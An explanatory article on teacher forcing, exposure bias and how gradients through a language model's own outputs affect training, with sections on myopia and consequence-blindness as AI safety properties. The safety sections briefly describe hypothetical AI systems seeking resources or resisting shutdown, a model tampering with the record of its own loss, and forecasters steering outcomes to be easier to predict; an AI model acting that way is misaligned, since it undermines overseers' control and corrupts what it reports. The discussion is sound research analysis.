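# Teacher forcing, exposure bias and training on a model's own outputs

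## Teacher forcing and exposure bias explained

Teacher forcing is a method for training models that produce sequences one piece at a time, such as the language models behind chatbots. During training, the model predicts each piece from the correct pieces before it, even where its own earlier predictions would have been wrong. Once the model is in use, nobody can supply the correct pieces, so it continues from what it has already produced. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Since 2015 they have proposed many remedies, and they still disagree about how much harm it does.

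A language model works on tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. The tokens before a given position are called the prefix. The model uses the prefix to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Models that predict each token from the ones before it are called autoregressive. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, applies the term to everything from n-gram models, which use only the last few words, to recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind most current language models.

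The chain rule of probability turns a forecaster of single tokens into a model of whole sequences. For a sequence of n tokens,

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

This is an identity and involves no approximation. To train the model, one takes a sequence from the data, takes the logarithm of each factor, adds them up and flips the sign:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ).

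This is the cross-entropy loss. It is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens in the data. θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Modern models have between a billion and a trillion of them, according to *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026). The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the model's calculations, and training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is teacher-forced because the prefix, the tokens to the right of the bar, always comes from the data.

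### One sentence in training and in use

Suppose the data contain the sentence "The dog barked loudly", with each word as one token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Position | Prefix in training | Correct token | Its probability | Loss | Prefix in one generated run | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | The | 0.20 | 1.61 | (empty) | The |
| 2 | The | dog | 0.05 | 3.00 | The | cat |
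| 3 | The dog | barked | 0.25 | 1.39 | The cat | barked |
| 4 | The dog barked | loudly | 0.10 | 2.30 | The cat barked | at |

The training loss for the sentence is the sum of the fifth column, about 8.3. At position 2, the model may well favour "cat", say with probability 0.08. The update raises the probability of "dog" after "The" and lowers the total probability of the alternatives, since the probabilities at each position must sum to one. The model still predicts position 3 from "The dog", so no term in the loss depends on what would have followed "The cat".

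In free-running generation, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again on the result. In the run above, "cat" is a good second word, but the unlucky draw of "barked" after it leaves the model at position 4 with a prefix that few documents contain. Training on the original sentence gave the model no practice at continuing from that prefix.

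People use "next-token prediction" to mean both teacher forcing in training and autoregression at inference, where the model takes its own outputs as input. This has muddled some of the debate about language models. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates the two and argues that a common criticism of such models confuses them.

Amo Alonso and Pavone, who approach the subject from control engineering, describe teacher forcing as a correction that overwrites the system's state at every step. The replacement value does not depend on the model's output, so the derivative of the next prefix with respect to that output is zero. Later losses can still affect earlier positions through the model's internal calculations, but not through its choice of token.

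### Origins, and why the method has lasted

The name "teacher forcing" comes from Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Williams and Zipser mainly wanted to compute exact gradients for such networks while they run, and they mentioned teacher forcing as a technique already in frequent use. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reproduces their definition, in which the network's later computation uses the correct value for a unit's output, the "teacher signal", instead of what the unit produced, wherever the correct value is known.

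Teacher forcing is hard to avoid in language models because it follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) treats "teacher forcing" as the recurrent-network name for maximum-likelihood training. Schmidt goes further, arguing that each factor in the chain rule is conditioned on the true prefix, so maximizing likelihood alone gives no reason to use generated tokens there. With enough capacity, a model trained this way can match the distribution of its training data.

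Teacher forcing is also stable. Early in training, a model produces nearly random tokens, and it learns little from a prefix made of them. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) compared teacher forcing with always feeding the model its own samples during training. On image captioning, with 75,000 training images, the teacher-forced baseline scored 28.8 on BLEU-4, which measures how much the output shares runs of up to four words with human-written references. The self-fed model scored 11.2. On a second task, producing parse trees for sentences, self-fed training often led to invalid trees. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of teacher forcing somewhat. The self-fed model still had to predict the reference caption word by word, even after its own words had diverged from it, so part of its failure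 may come from targets that didn't fit its input.

With teacher forcing, a transformer can compute its predictions for every position in a text in parallel during training, which the recurrent networks of 1989 could not do. Each position draws on earlier positions directly, through attention, and a mask hides the later ones. Because the data supply every prefix in advance, one pass through the model produces all the predictions. Training on a 1,000-token document therefore takes one pass, whereas generating it takes 1,000 sequential steps. Any method that needs generated text during training loses some of this parallelism. Lamb and colleagues, who used such a method, reported about three times the training time of plain teacher forcing on a character-level task, though part of the extra time went on a second network. They also warned that naively combining their method with PixelRNN, an image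 generator that computes in parallel only when it has the true pixels, would be very slow.

Teacher forcing remains standard in 2026. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, developers use it in pretraining, the first and largest stage, which uses a huge general corpus, and in supervised fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of demonstrations. They optimise the model over its own outputs only in the reinforcement-learning stage that follows.

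### What exposure bias is

Bengio and colleagues described the problem before it was called exposure bias. They wrote that a wrong token early on can take the model to a part of its state space far from anything it visited in training, which leads to further bad choices. Researchers in imitation learning had found the same problem years earlier in systems that learn a sequence of decisions from an expert's example. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "exposure bias" for the discrepancy that arises when a model sees only real data in training and never its own predictions.

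That definition concerns only the model's inputs. Ranzato and colleagues also claimed that errors will quickly accumulate as a result, which needs separate evidence. Schmidt distinguishes teacher forcing, the cause "if any", from exposure bias, the symptom, and argues that the underlying problem is a failure to generalise. A simple argument supports this view. Suppose a model had exactly the right probabilities after every prefix that the data can produce. Its first token would follow the data's distribution, as would its second given the first, and so on to the end. Its own prefixes would then be statistically indistinguishable from real ones, and the mismatch would vanish without any change to the training method. Exposure bias can therefore hurt only to the extent that a model is imperfect, and how much it hurts depends on how well the model handles prefixes that differ slightly from those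 it was trained on.

A low training loss does not show that a model will perform well when it generates from its own outputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone point to an old result about fitting models of machines and industrial plants. A model fitted to data from a system running without feedback can be arbitrarily poor in the conditions that feedback creates, even if its one-step prediction errors are small. Teacher forcing also fits the model without feedback, but during generation the model's outputs are fed back to it as inputs.

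*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) finds the same mismatch in newer models that do part of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. During training, the model is given target vectors, but in use it works from vectors it has produced itself, and the deviations build up along the span.

### Two problems that exposure bias is not

Even when the prefixes are familiar, a model's output can disappoint because cross-entropy scores single tokens, while users care about the whole text. If the reference reads "The dog barked loudly", probability placed on "hound" does not lower the loss at position 2, even if the resulting sentence would be acceptable. Ranzato and colleagues listed this as a separate drawback, and Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, named it loss-evaluation mismatch. A training method can address exposure bias without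 fixing this mismatch. For example, two of the methods that Ranzato and colleagues compared feed the model its own predictions during training but still score it one word at a time.

Search errors are the other source of confusion. In tasks like translation, the software that generates text often tries to find the most probable sequence, but it can fail. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "The" 0.4, but the best continuation of "A" has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of "The" has 0.9. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, starts with "A" and produces a sequence with probability 0.18 at best, while the best sequence starting with "The" has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces these errors by keeping several partial sequences at each step. The errors come from the search procedure and would occur even if every probability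 in the model were correct.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured search errors exactly by building a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation under an English–German transformer. On 2,169 sentences, greedy decoding missed this translation 73.6% of the time, and a beam of ten missed it 57.7% of the time. But eliminating search errors lowered the BLEU score from 30.3 to 2.1, because the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of sentences.

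The model's bad probabilities caused that collapse, and exposure bias doesn't explain them well. The score of an empty translation depends on a single prediction, the probability that the sentence ends immediately given the source sentence and an empty prefix. That prefix is the same in training and in use. Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the problem to a general bias towards short outputs, which persisted when they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source's length. A strange output or a poor score is therefore not enough to establish exposure bias without evidence that the model does worse because it generated the prefix itself.

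### Why AI safety researchers take an interest

The same missing link between a model's outputs and its later inputs makes teacher forcing attractive to safety researchers. Repeated sentences are very easy to predict, so a model that could steer a text into repetition would make its later predictions more accurate. Teacher forcing never rewards this, because the next prefix comes from the data whichever token the model favours. The LessWrong essay *how llms are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training "consequence-blind" and links the property to a long-standing worry that AI systems will seek resources or resist being shut down because doing so helps with almost any goal. Such behaviour is useful only through its effects, and training that never credits a model for the effects of its outputs gives it less reason to learn to steer what comes next.

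In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a formal safety argument on a broader version of this idea. They propose a predictor whose training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, with no feedback from its predictions' effects on the world. They argue that harm requiring many coordinated steps is very unlikely to arise by accident. A training process would need some signal of getting closer to such harm to find it reliably, and their method provides no such signal.

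The claim covers only what training rewards, so a model could still go wrong in other ways. A consequence-blind model trained on human writing will still predict what ambitious or deceitful people say and do, and it will produce that text when run freely. The same group warns that next-token training may lead models to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, so their proposed predictor learns from records of who asserted what instead of learning to continue human text. The argument also assumes that the training data do not depend on the model, which is no longer true when developers train on text the model generated.

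## How to tell whether later losses influence earlier outputs

Judging whether a training method is consequence-blind requires the formula for its loss and some knowledge of how the software computes the gradient. Two questions then settle most cases: whose tokens form the prefix during training, and does the gradient include the effect of choosing those tokens on later losses?

In teacher forcing, the data supply every prefix, so the model has made no earlier choices for later losses to influence. When the model supplies some of the tokens, whether later losses influence those choices depends on details of the method that often aren't clear from its name. For example, a model that has just written "The cat" can learn what usually follows those words without learning whether "cat" was a good choice. This training addresses exposure bias. The model becomes more or less likely to write "cat"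 because of what came after only if the loss on the later words changes the probability of "cat".

### Hidden states, outputs and data

A later loss can affect what a model does at an earlier position by three routes. In the hidden-state route, a transformer predicting position 4 uses vectors it computed at positions 1 to 3, so backpropagation from the loss at position 4 also adjusts how the model computes those vectors. This also happens under teacher forcing, and teacher-forced models do learn to prepare for later tokens.

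In the output route, later losses influence earlier outputs through the text the model generates. A token that the model samples at position 2 becomes part of its input at position 3. If the model then does badly, training lowers the probability of that token after the same prefix.

The data route runs outside any single training example. A model's outputs may end up in later training data, or developers may train several models and keep the one whose outputs led to the best results. Neither effect appears in the gradient of the loss, so checking the loss function alone cannot rule out this route.

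### The gradient when a model samples its own text

Suppose a model with parameters θ generates a sequence y with probability p(y; θ) and then incurs a loss ℓ(y; θ) on it. The parameters matter twice, because they determine both how often each sequence comes up and how large the loss on it is. The expected loss is

J(θ) = Σ_y p(y; θ) ℓ(y; θ),

and the product rule gives

∇J = Σ_y p(y; θ) ∇ℓ(y; θ) + Σ_y ℓ(y; θ) ∇p(y; θ).

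The sum on the right is not yet an average over samples, because it lacks the factor p. But ∇ log p equals ∇p divided by p, so one can replace ∇p with p ∇ log p. Writing E for the average over sequences that the model generates,

∇J = E[∇ℓ(y; θ)] + E[ℓ(y; θ) ∇ log p(y; θ)].

One estimates the fixed-sample term, E[∇ℓ], by drawing a sequence, holding it fixed and differentiating the loss on it. This term includes the hidden-state route. The sampling term, E[ℓ ∇ log p], is the output route. It shifts probability away from sequences with a high loss and towards sequences with a low one.

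*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the same two terms for any calculation that mixes random draws with differentiable functions. The general formula multiplies the gradient of each draw's log-probability by the sum of all the losses downstream of that draw. The paper calls the sampling term the score-function estimator, and reinforcement-learning researchers call it REINFORCE.

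For text, log p(y) is a sum over tokens, so the sampling term splits into one piece per token:

E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ) ].

The formula leaves out losses from before position t because the token cannot affect them. Their contribution averages to zero, since probabilities always sum to one and so E[∇ log p] = Σ∇p = ∇1 = 0. The formula can also be used to test a training method. If the later losses ℓₜ₊₁ to ℓₙ are missing from the weight on token t, and no other gradient passes through the token, the method gives the token no credit for its effect on those losses, even if the model trains entirely on its own text.

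Teacher forcing has no sampling term because θ does not affect which sequences are in the data, so the fixed-sample term is the whole gradient. When a method trains on the model's own samples, the computed gradient can still lack the sampling term. Sampling a token is not differentiable, because a slight change in the probabilities either leaves the drawn token unchanged or replaces it with another. Backpropagation needs differentiable steps, so *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) adopts the convention that every sampling operation has a gradient of zero. A programmer who samples a sequence, computes a loss on it and calls the usual differentiation routine therefore gets only the fixed-sample term, even without intending to omit the sampling term.

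### Stop-gradients and how to read them

A stop-gradient on the sampled tokens and their probabilities explicitly removes the sampling term. A stop-gradient passes a value through unchanged but has a gradient of zero. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson point out that no ordinary mathematical function does both, and they treat the stop-gradient as notation for commands such as `detach` in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

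A stop-gradient somewhere in the code does not prove that the output route is closed, however. Programmers usually implement the sampling term with a substitute loss,

stop-gradient(ℓ) × log p(y; θ),

whose ordinary gradient is ℓ ∇ log p. The stop-gradient here covers only the weight, and credit flows through the log-probability. So one has to look at what the stop-gradient encloses.

Experienced developers get this wrong in reinforcement learning for language models, which often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y) − log p_ref(y) over the model's own samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found open-source projects and papers that estimate the KL divergence from samples and then differentiate the estimate directly. For the plain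 estimate, log p(y) − log p_ref(y), the fixed-sample term is E[∇ log p], which is zero. The penalty's entire gradient comes from the sampling term, so without that term the penalty adds noise and, on average, does not restrain drift.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with this faulty penalty, at four strengths. Training became unstable at two of the strengths for one model and at three for the other. It was stable when they moved the same estimate into the reward, which supplies the sampling term. Training also stayed stable when they directly differentiated a second popular estimate, which includes a correction to reduce noise, even though this also gives the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos had shown that the gradient of the correction minimises the KL divergence in the opposite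 direction. This still pulls the model towards the reference, which is probably why training stayed stable.

### A two-token example

Suppose each sequence in a dataset has two tokens. The first is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. The second is always *c* after *a*, and is *d* or *e* with equal probability after *b*. The model assigns probability q to *a* and has already learned the right probabilities for the second token, so its second-token loss is 0 after *a* and ln 2, about 0.693, after *b*.

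Under teacher forcing, the expected loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) + 0.4 × 0.693.

The last part doesn't depend on q, since the data contain *b* 40% of the time whatever the model predicts. The minimum is at q = 0.60, the true frequency.

Now suppose that the first token is still scored against the data, but the world continues from the token that the model draws. The model draws *b* with probability 1 − q, so the expected loss becomes

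−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) + 0.693(1 − q).

If credit flows, training minimises all of this, and q rises to about 0.735.

| Training | q | First-token loss | Second-token loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.277 | 0.950 |
| Own first token, stop-gradient | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.277 | 0.950 |
| Own first token, credit flows | 0.735 | 0.716 | 0.184 | 0.900 |

The losses are computed with natural logarithms, so they are in nats. For the model that receives credit, the loss is about 0.043 nats higher on the first token and about 0.094 nats lower on the second. The model now overstates the frequency of *a*, and training rewards this error because what follows *a* is easier to predict.

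The sampling term produces this entire shift. At q = 0.6 the first-token loss is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. When the model draws *a*, the second-token loss is zero, so the sampling term is too. When it draws *b*, the term is 0.693 times the slope of ln(1 − q), which is −2.5, giving about −1.73. The model draws *b* 40% of the time, so the term averages −0.693. Because this slope is negative, raising q lowers the expected loss. Training therefore raises q until the first-token loss rises as fast as the expected second-token loss falls.

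With a stop-gradient, the model still trains on the same kind of self-generated prefixes, but the −0.693 disappears and q stays at 0.60. The model can learn how to continue from *b* without learning to avoid it. If only the second-token loss counted, nothing would tie the first token to the data, so the loss would be lowest at q = 1 and the model would never write *b*.

### Where the main methods stand

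Scheduled sampling replaces some of the data tokens in the prefix with tokens from the model. On-policy distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities on text the student generated. In professor forcing, a second network learns to distinguish teacher-forced runs from free-running ones, while the model learns to make them indistinguishable. Soft inputs avoid random sampling. In the version that Ranzato and colleagues tested, the model receives a weighted mixture of the k words to which it assigned the highest probability. MIXER, from the same group, starts with cross-entropy training and gradually moves to REINFORCE.

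| Method | Source of the prefix | Output route | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Data | Closed | The model's choices never enter the prefix |
| Scheduled sampling, original form | Data and model, mixed at random | Closed | The software treats sampled tokens as constants |
| On-policy distillation, token-level gradient | Model | Closed | Each token gets credit only for the match at its own position |
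| On-policy distillation, sequence-level gradient | Model | Open | Mismatches at later positions also weight the token's log-probability gradient |
| Professor forcing | Data in one run, model in another | Closed at sampled tokens | Backpropagation reaches hidden states but cannot cross a discrete draw |
| Soft top-k inputs | Model, as a mixture of words | Open | Backpropagation passes through the mixture weights |
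| REINFORCE and MIXER | Model; in MIXER, data at first | Open | The reward for the finished text weights the log-probability gradients |

With soft inputs, gradients from later losses can reach earlier outputs without a sampling term. The model feeds a mixture of words into the next step instead of a single sampled word, so the next input depends smoothly on the model's probabilities and ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradient.

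Ranzato and colleagues classified four methods in much the same way in 2015. They recorded separately whether each method avoids exposure bias and whether gradients run through the inputs it selects. By their account, scheduled sampling avoids exposure bias, but no gradient passes through the model's predictions.

The two distillation rows show how little a method's name can reveal. The KL divergence between two models over whole sequences equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token. It seems natural, then, to compute the gradient at each token and add the results. Tang and Munos show that this gives only part of the gradient, because an earlier token also determines which prefixes the student will face later. The missing part is

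E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × Σₛ₍ₛ﹥ₜ₎ log(p(yₛ | …) / p_ref(yₛ | …)) ],

in which every token carries the mismatches that came after it. They distilled a 70-billion-parameter teacher into an 8-billion-parameter student on mathematics prompts. The full gradient reduced the sequence-level divergence faster than the best token-level version, and faster still with techniques to reduce its noise. Since that divergence is the very quantity the full gradient targets, the result confirms the derivation but leaves open whether the student solves more problems.

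In every row, later losses can influence earlier outputs through the hidden-state route, unless someone blocks it with stop-gradients inside the model. Whether they can also do so through the data route can't be determined from the table, because it depends on what developers do with the outputs afterwards.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

The same missing term matters when a prediction influences events. Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system that forecasts whether an event will happen, and people react to the forecast. If the system announces probability p, the event happens with probability f(p). A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, and they call such a forecast a fixed point.

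Taking the gradient inside the average over outcomes treats the outcome that occurred as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. Taking the gradient outside the average also accounts for how changing the forecast would change the probabilities of the outcomes. The sampling term is the difference between the two gradients.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), a paper based partly on this work, gives an example in which the results differ widely. Suppose f(p) = 0.8 − 0.97 × (0.8 − p) for forecasts up to 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8 above that. The only accurate forecast is 0.8, and its expected logarithmic loss is about 0.50 nats. A forecast of 0.1 is slightly wrong, since it makes the event happen with probability 0.121, but its expected loss is only about 0.37 because the outcome is more certain and so easier to predict. Training that credits the forecaster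 for its influence therefore favours 0.1 over 0.8. With the gradient inside the average, a forecaster that starts at 0.1 predicts the event slightly less often than it happens, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 0.8.

The paper proves that the conflict is typical for all strictly proper scoring rules, meaning rules under which the true probability is the uniquely best forecast when forecasts have no influence. Under mild conditions, if one draws a smooth f at random, the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate with probability one, leaving aside forecasts on the boundary, such as exactly 0 or 1.

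Treutlein and Hudson prefer forecasters with a stop-gradient because they report their beliefs and do not select among fixed points, but they don't claim that such forecasters are safe. A fixed point can be harmful, and if there are several, the starting point and training details determine which one results. They also describe how the data route can bypass the stop-gradient. If developers search over training settings and keep those with the lowest accumulated loss, the search favours settings that exploit the forecaster's influence, even though no single gradient step favours exploiting it.

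### Three senses of myopia

AI safety researchers often describe training that ignores later effects as "myopic", but the word has covered several different properties. The 2023 post *how llms are and are not myopic* separates three of them:

- Cognitive myopia means that the model does not consider the future at all.
- Value myopia means that only the accuracy of the next prediction counts, so the model never gives up any of it for better predictions later.
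- Consequence-blindness means that the model chooses its outputs independently of their effects on the future.

According to the post, ordinary pretraining on human text aims at only the last of these. To predict the next move in a chess game, a model may have to work out how the opponent would reply, so training rewards thinking ahead even when only the next token counts. Later losses also shape the computation at earlier positions through the hidden states, which rules out value myopia.

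Value myopia and consequence-blindness are easy to confuse, because a model that lacks either may sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld separated them with a small model that has three parts. The data are triples (x, z₁, z₂), and the task is to predict z₁ from x, then z₂ from x and z₁:

y = f(x), prediction of z₁ = g₁(y), prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁).

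The part f turns x into an internal representation that both predictors use. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the loss on z₁, and it adjusts f and g₂ to reduce the loss on z₂. As in teacher forcing, g₂ receives the true z₁.

The loss on z₂ never affects how g₁ is trained. Suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, and very hard to predict when z₁ is 1. Training doesn't push g₁ to predict 0 more often than the data warrant. g₁ also won't learn to hide useful information in its output. Oesterheld imagines that z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one, which g₂ is too small to compute unaided. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals, and g₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. But g₂ never sees that output in training, and the decimals slightly worsen the prediction of z₁, so training removes them.

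Both losses train the shared part f. If f is too small for both predictors to be perfectly accurate, training will reduce accuracy on z₁ where this improves accuracy on z₂ by more, so f lacks value myopia. It is still consequence-blind, because g₁'s prediction doesn't affect what g₂ receives.

Oesterheld then asks what would change if g₂ received g₁'s output during training. Nothing would change for g₁, provided that only the loss on z₁ updates its parameters. But f would change a lot, because training would push it to represent x in ways that lead g₁ to produce outputs helpful to g₂, unless a stop-gradient blocked that path. A transformer resembles f more than g₁, since the same parameters compute the predictions at every position. Its consequence-blindness therefore depends on preventing later losses from training it through its earlier outputs, either by using prefixes from the data or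 by blocking credit assignment through the model's own tokens.

### Earlier work on partial agency

These distinctions grew out of a discussion that began several years earlier on the alignment forums. In 2019 Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* brought together two ideas that colleagues had been discussing, "myopia" and "stop-gradients", and a third that Demski called "directionality". In each case, a system optimises through only some of the channels by which it affects its score. Demski's main example is that a good predictor changes its belief when the belief and the world disagree, although changing the world would reduce the error just as well.

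The essay explains why supervised learning tends to work in this one direction. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. The gradient on the earlier question would penalise the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. The gradient on the later question would reward the parts that exploited the easier question, which need not be the same ones. The parts that produce the manipulation are therefore penalised without necessarily being rewarded, so the manipulation tends to die out. Demski allows that it could survive if the same parts happened to do both jobs. Reinforcement learning differs because it tracks how useful behaviour is across time, so it can credit a later benefit to the choice that produced it.

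In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a system could be myopic and still change the world to match its predictions. A sufficiently capable model might tamper with the computer's record of the current answer, which would lower its loss immediately. One reply called this very unlikely, since the model would have to acquire a goal that refers to a particular location in the memory of the computer running it, and simpler goals would fit the training data too. Even so, a system that ignores all later losses can still benefit from influencing the current one, so the three names do not describe quite the same property.

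*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post, distinguishes how developers train a model from how it reasons, and argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. Its example is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and -10 in the next. An agent that values only the current episode should press it, but the post describes several reasons it might not. The agent might reason that earlier versions of itself think the same way, so its not pressing is evidence that they didn't press either and spared it the penalty. Or it might be unsure which episode it is in. If the penalty fell on every episode after the thousandth, an agent that thought it more than 10% likely to be in one of those would do better not to press.

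Both arguments assume an agent with unusually sophisticated reasoning about its own situation. The post also gives a simpler case, in which an agent has the immediate goal of not pressing the button. This agent would look patient even though it placed no value on the future, so behaviour alone cannot establish whether an agent is myopic.

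## How teacher-forced models still learn to prepare for later tokens

Under teacher forcing, later positions can still use hidden states computed at earlier ones, so a model can learn to do work at one position that is useful only at a later one. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure how much models do this, and the results vary with the model, the data and the test.

### The gradient as a sum over pairs of positions

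Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, isolate the effect by pretending that the model has a separate copy of its parameters at each position. The loss at position j then depends on copies 1 to j, since the attention mask hides everything later. In reality all the copies are the same, so the chain rule adds up their gradients:

∇L = Σᵢ ∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∇ᵢℓⱼ.

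Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the copy at position i. In a grid with a row for each i and a column for each j, the first sum adds the diagonal terms, which train each position to predict its own next token. The second sum adds the off-diagonal terms, which train the computation at position i to reduce the losses at later positions.

Wu and colleagues measured the sums of the diagonal and off-diagonal gradient terms at successive stages of training for Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. The diagonal sum was consistently larger, even though a text of 1,000 positions has only 1,000 diagonal terms and 499,500 off-diagonal ones.

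Earlier work had shown that simple classifiers can often predict later tokens from a model's hidden states before the model reaches them. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the off-diagonal terms train the model to compute something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones. An example would be keeping count of open brackets in a program when the next token is obviously a variable name. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones that later positions need, so the model prepares for later tokens without being trained to. For example, recognising that a text is in French helps predict the next word and every word after it.

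Wu and colleagues separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs by training a model without the off-diagonal terms, which they call *myopic descent*. Each position reads a detached copy of the earlier hidden states. It can use whatever they contain, and its loss trains the weights that read them, but its loss cannot change how the model computed them. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best model under this restriction and the best model without it. The larger the gap, the more pre-caching adds to what breadcrumbs already provide.

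The paper proves that myopic descent finds the intended kind of model, but only under assumptions that include a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Deep networks don't generally have such a loss, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

### Training without the off-diagonal terms

The first experiment uses a task designed to require pre-caching. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and the result of a biased coin flip, which is 1 with probability p. If the flip gives 0, the correct output is xₙ. If it gives 1, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The value sin(10xₙ) never helps at position n, but it may be needed at any of the next ten positions.

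A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing one sine at each position in its first layer and adding ten stored values in its second. Without the stored values, it has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers in one step. Wu and colleagues trained small transformers both ways and divided the losses by p to make them comparable. On this scale, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

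| p | Chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training produced the pre-caching solution even when nine out of ten stored values would go unused. The myopic models did little better than always outputting zero. Linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from hidden states, confirmed that the ordinary model held sin(10xₙ) after its first layer.

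The result was very different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A control without access to earlier positions, which worked like a bigram model, scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier context, and worse later on.

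They also measured how much accuracy the ordinary model loses at each position by preparing for later ones. They trained another model that took its past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model, so its own computation at each position only had to help predict the next token. This "locally myopic" model scored 3.26, only 0.02 better. At this size, then, preparing for later tokens reduces accuracy on the next one only slightly, and most of what later positions use seems to be breadcrumbs.

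Arithmetic depends more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained the same design to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, apparently because it used the extra positions for calculation, but the myopic model did worse with it. Predicting another zero requires no calculation, so myopic training doesn't teach the model to do any at those positions.

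The gap also seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the off-diagonal terms, and the gap widened steadily from 70 million parameters upwards. But these models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, so the myopic versions began with whatever pre-caching they had already learned. This makes the gaps hard to compare with the one for GPT-2, and they may understate how much myopic training from scratch would hurt performance.

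Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had seen a similar trend in informal experiments described in 2023. They trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the settings separately for each architecture. Myopia barely reduced the smallest model's performance, but the reduction grew with model size. The researchers had no quantitative results to share, called the experiments preliminary and asked readers not to treat them as strong evidence.

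### Where seemingly useless features come from

Removing the off-diagonal terms shows how much a model depends on pre-caching, but not which features pre-caching produces. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace the training signal behind single features, by which they mean directions in a model's hidden states. They pick one layer and one position and split the gradient according to how it relates to the hidden state there:

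- The *direct* part passes through that hidden state to the prediction of the next token.
- The *pre-cached* part passes through it to predictions at later positions.
- The *shared* part does not pass through it at all. It still affects the hidden state, because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position.

To compute the split, they place a stop-gradient on the chosen hidden state. The direct part is what this removes from the gradient of the next-token loss, the pre-cached part is what it removes from the gradients of later losses, and the shared part is the remainder. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

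The shared part adds an explanation besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs. A feature can appear where it is useless for the next token because the model learned it at other positions, where it was useful, and uses the same parameters at every position. Rofin and colleagues remove this effect by training models with one set of parameters for the early positions and another for the rest.

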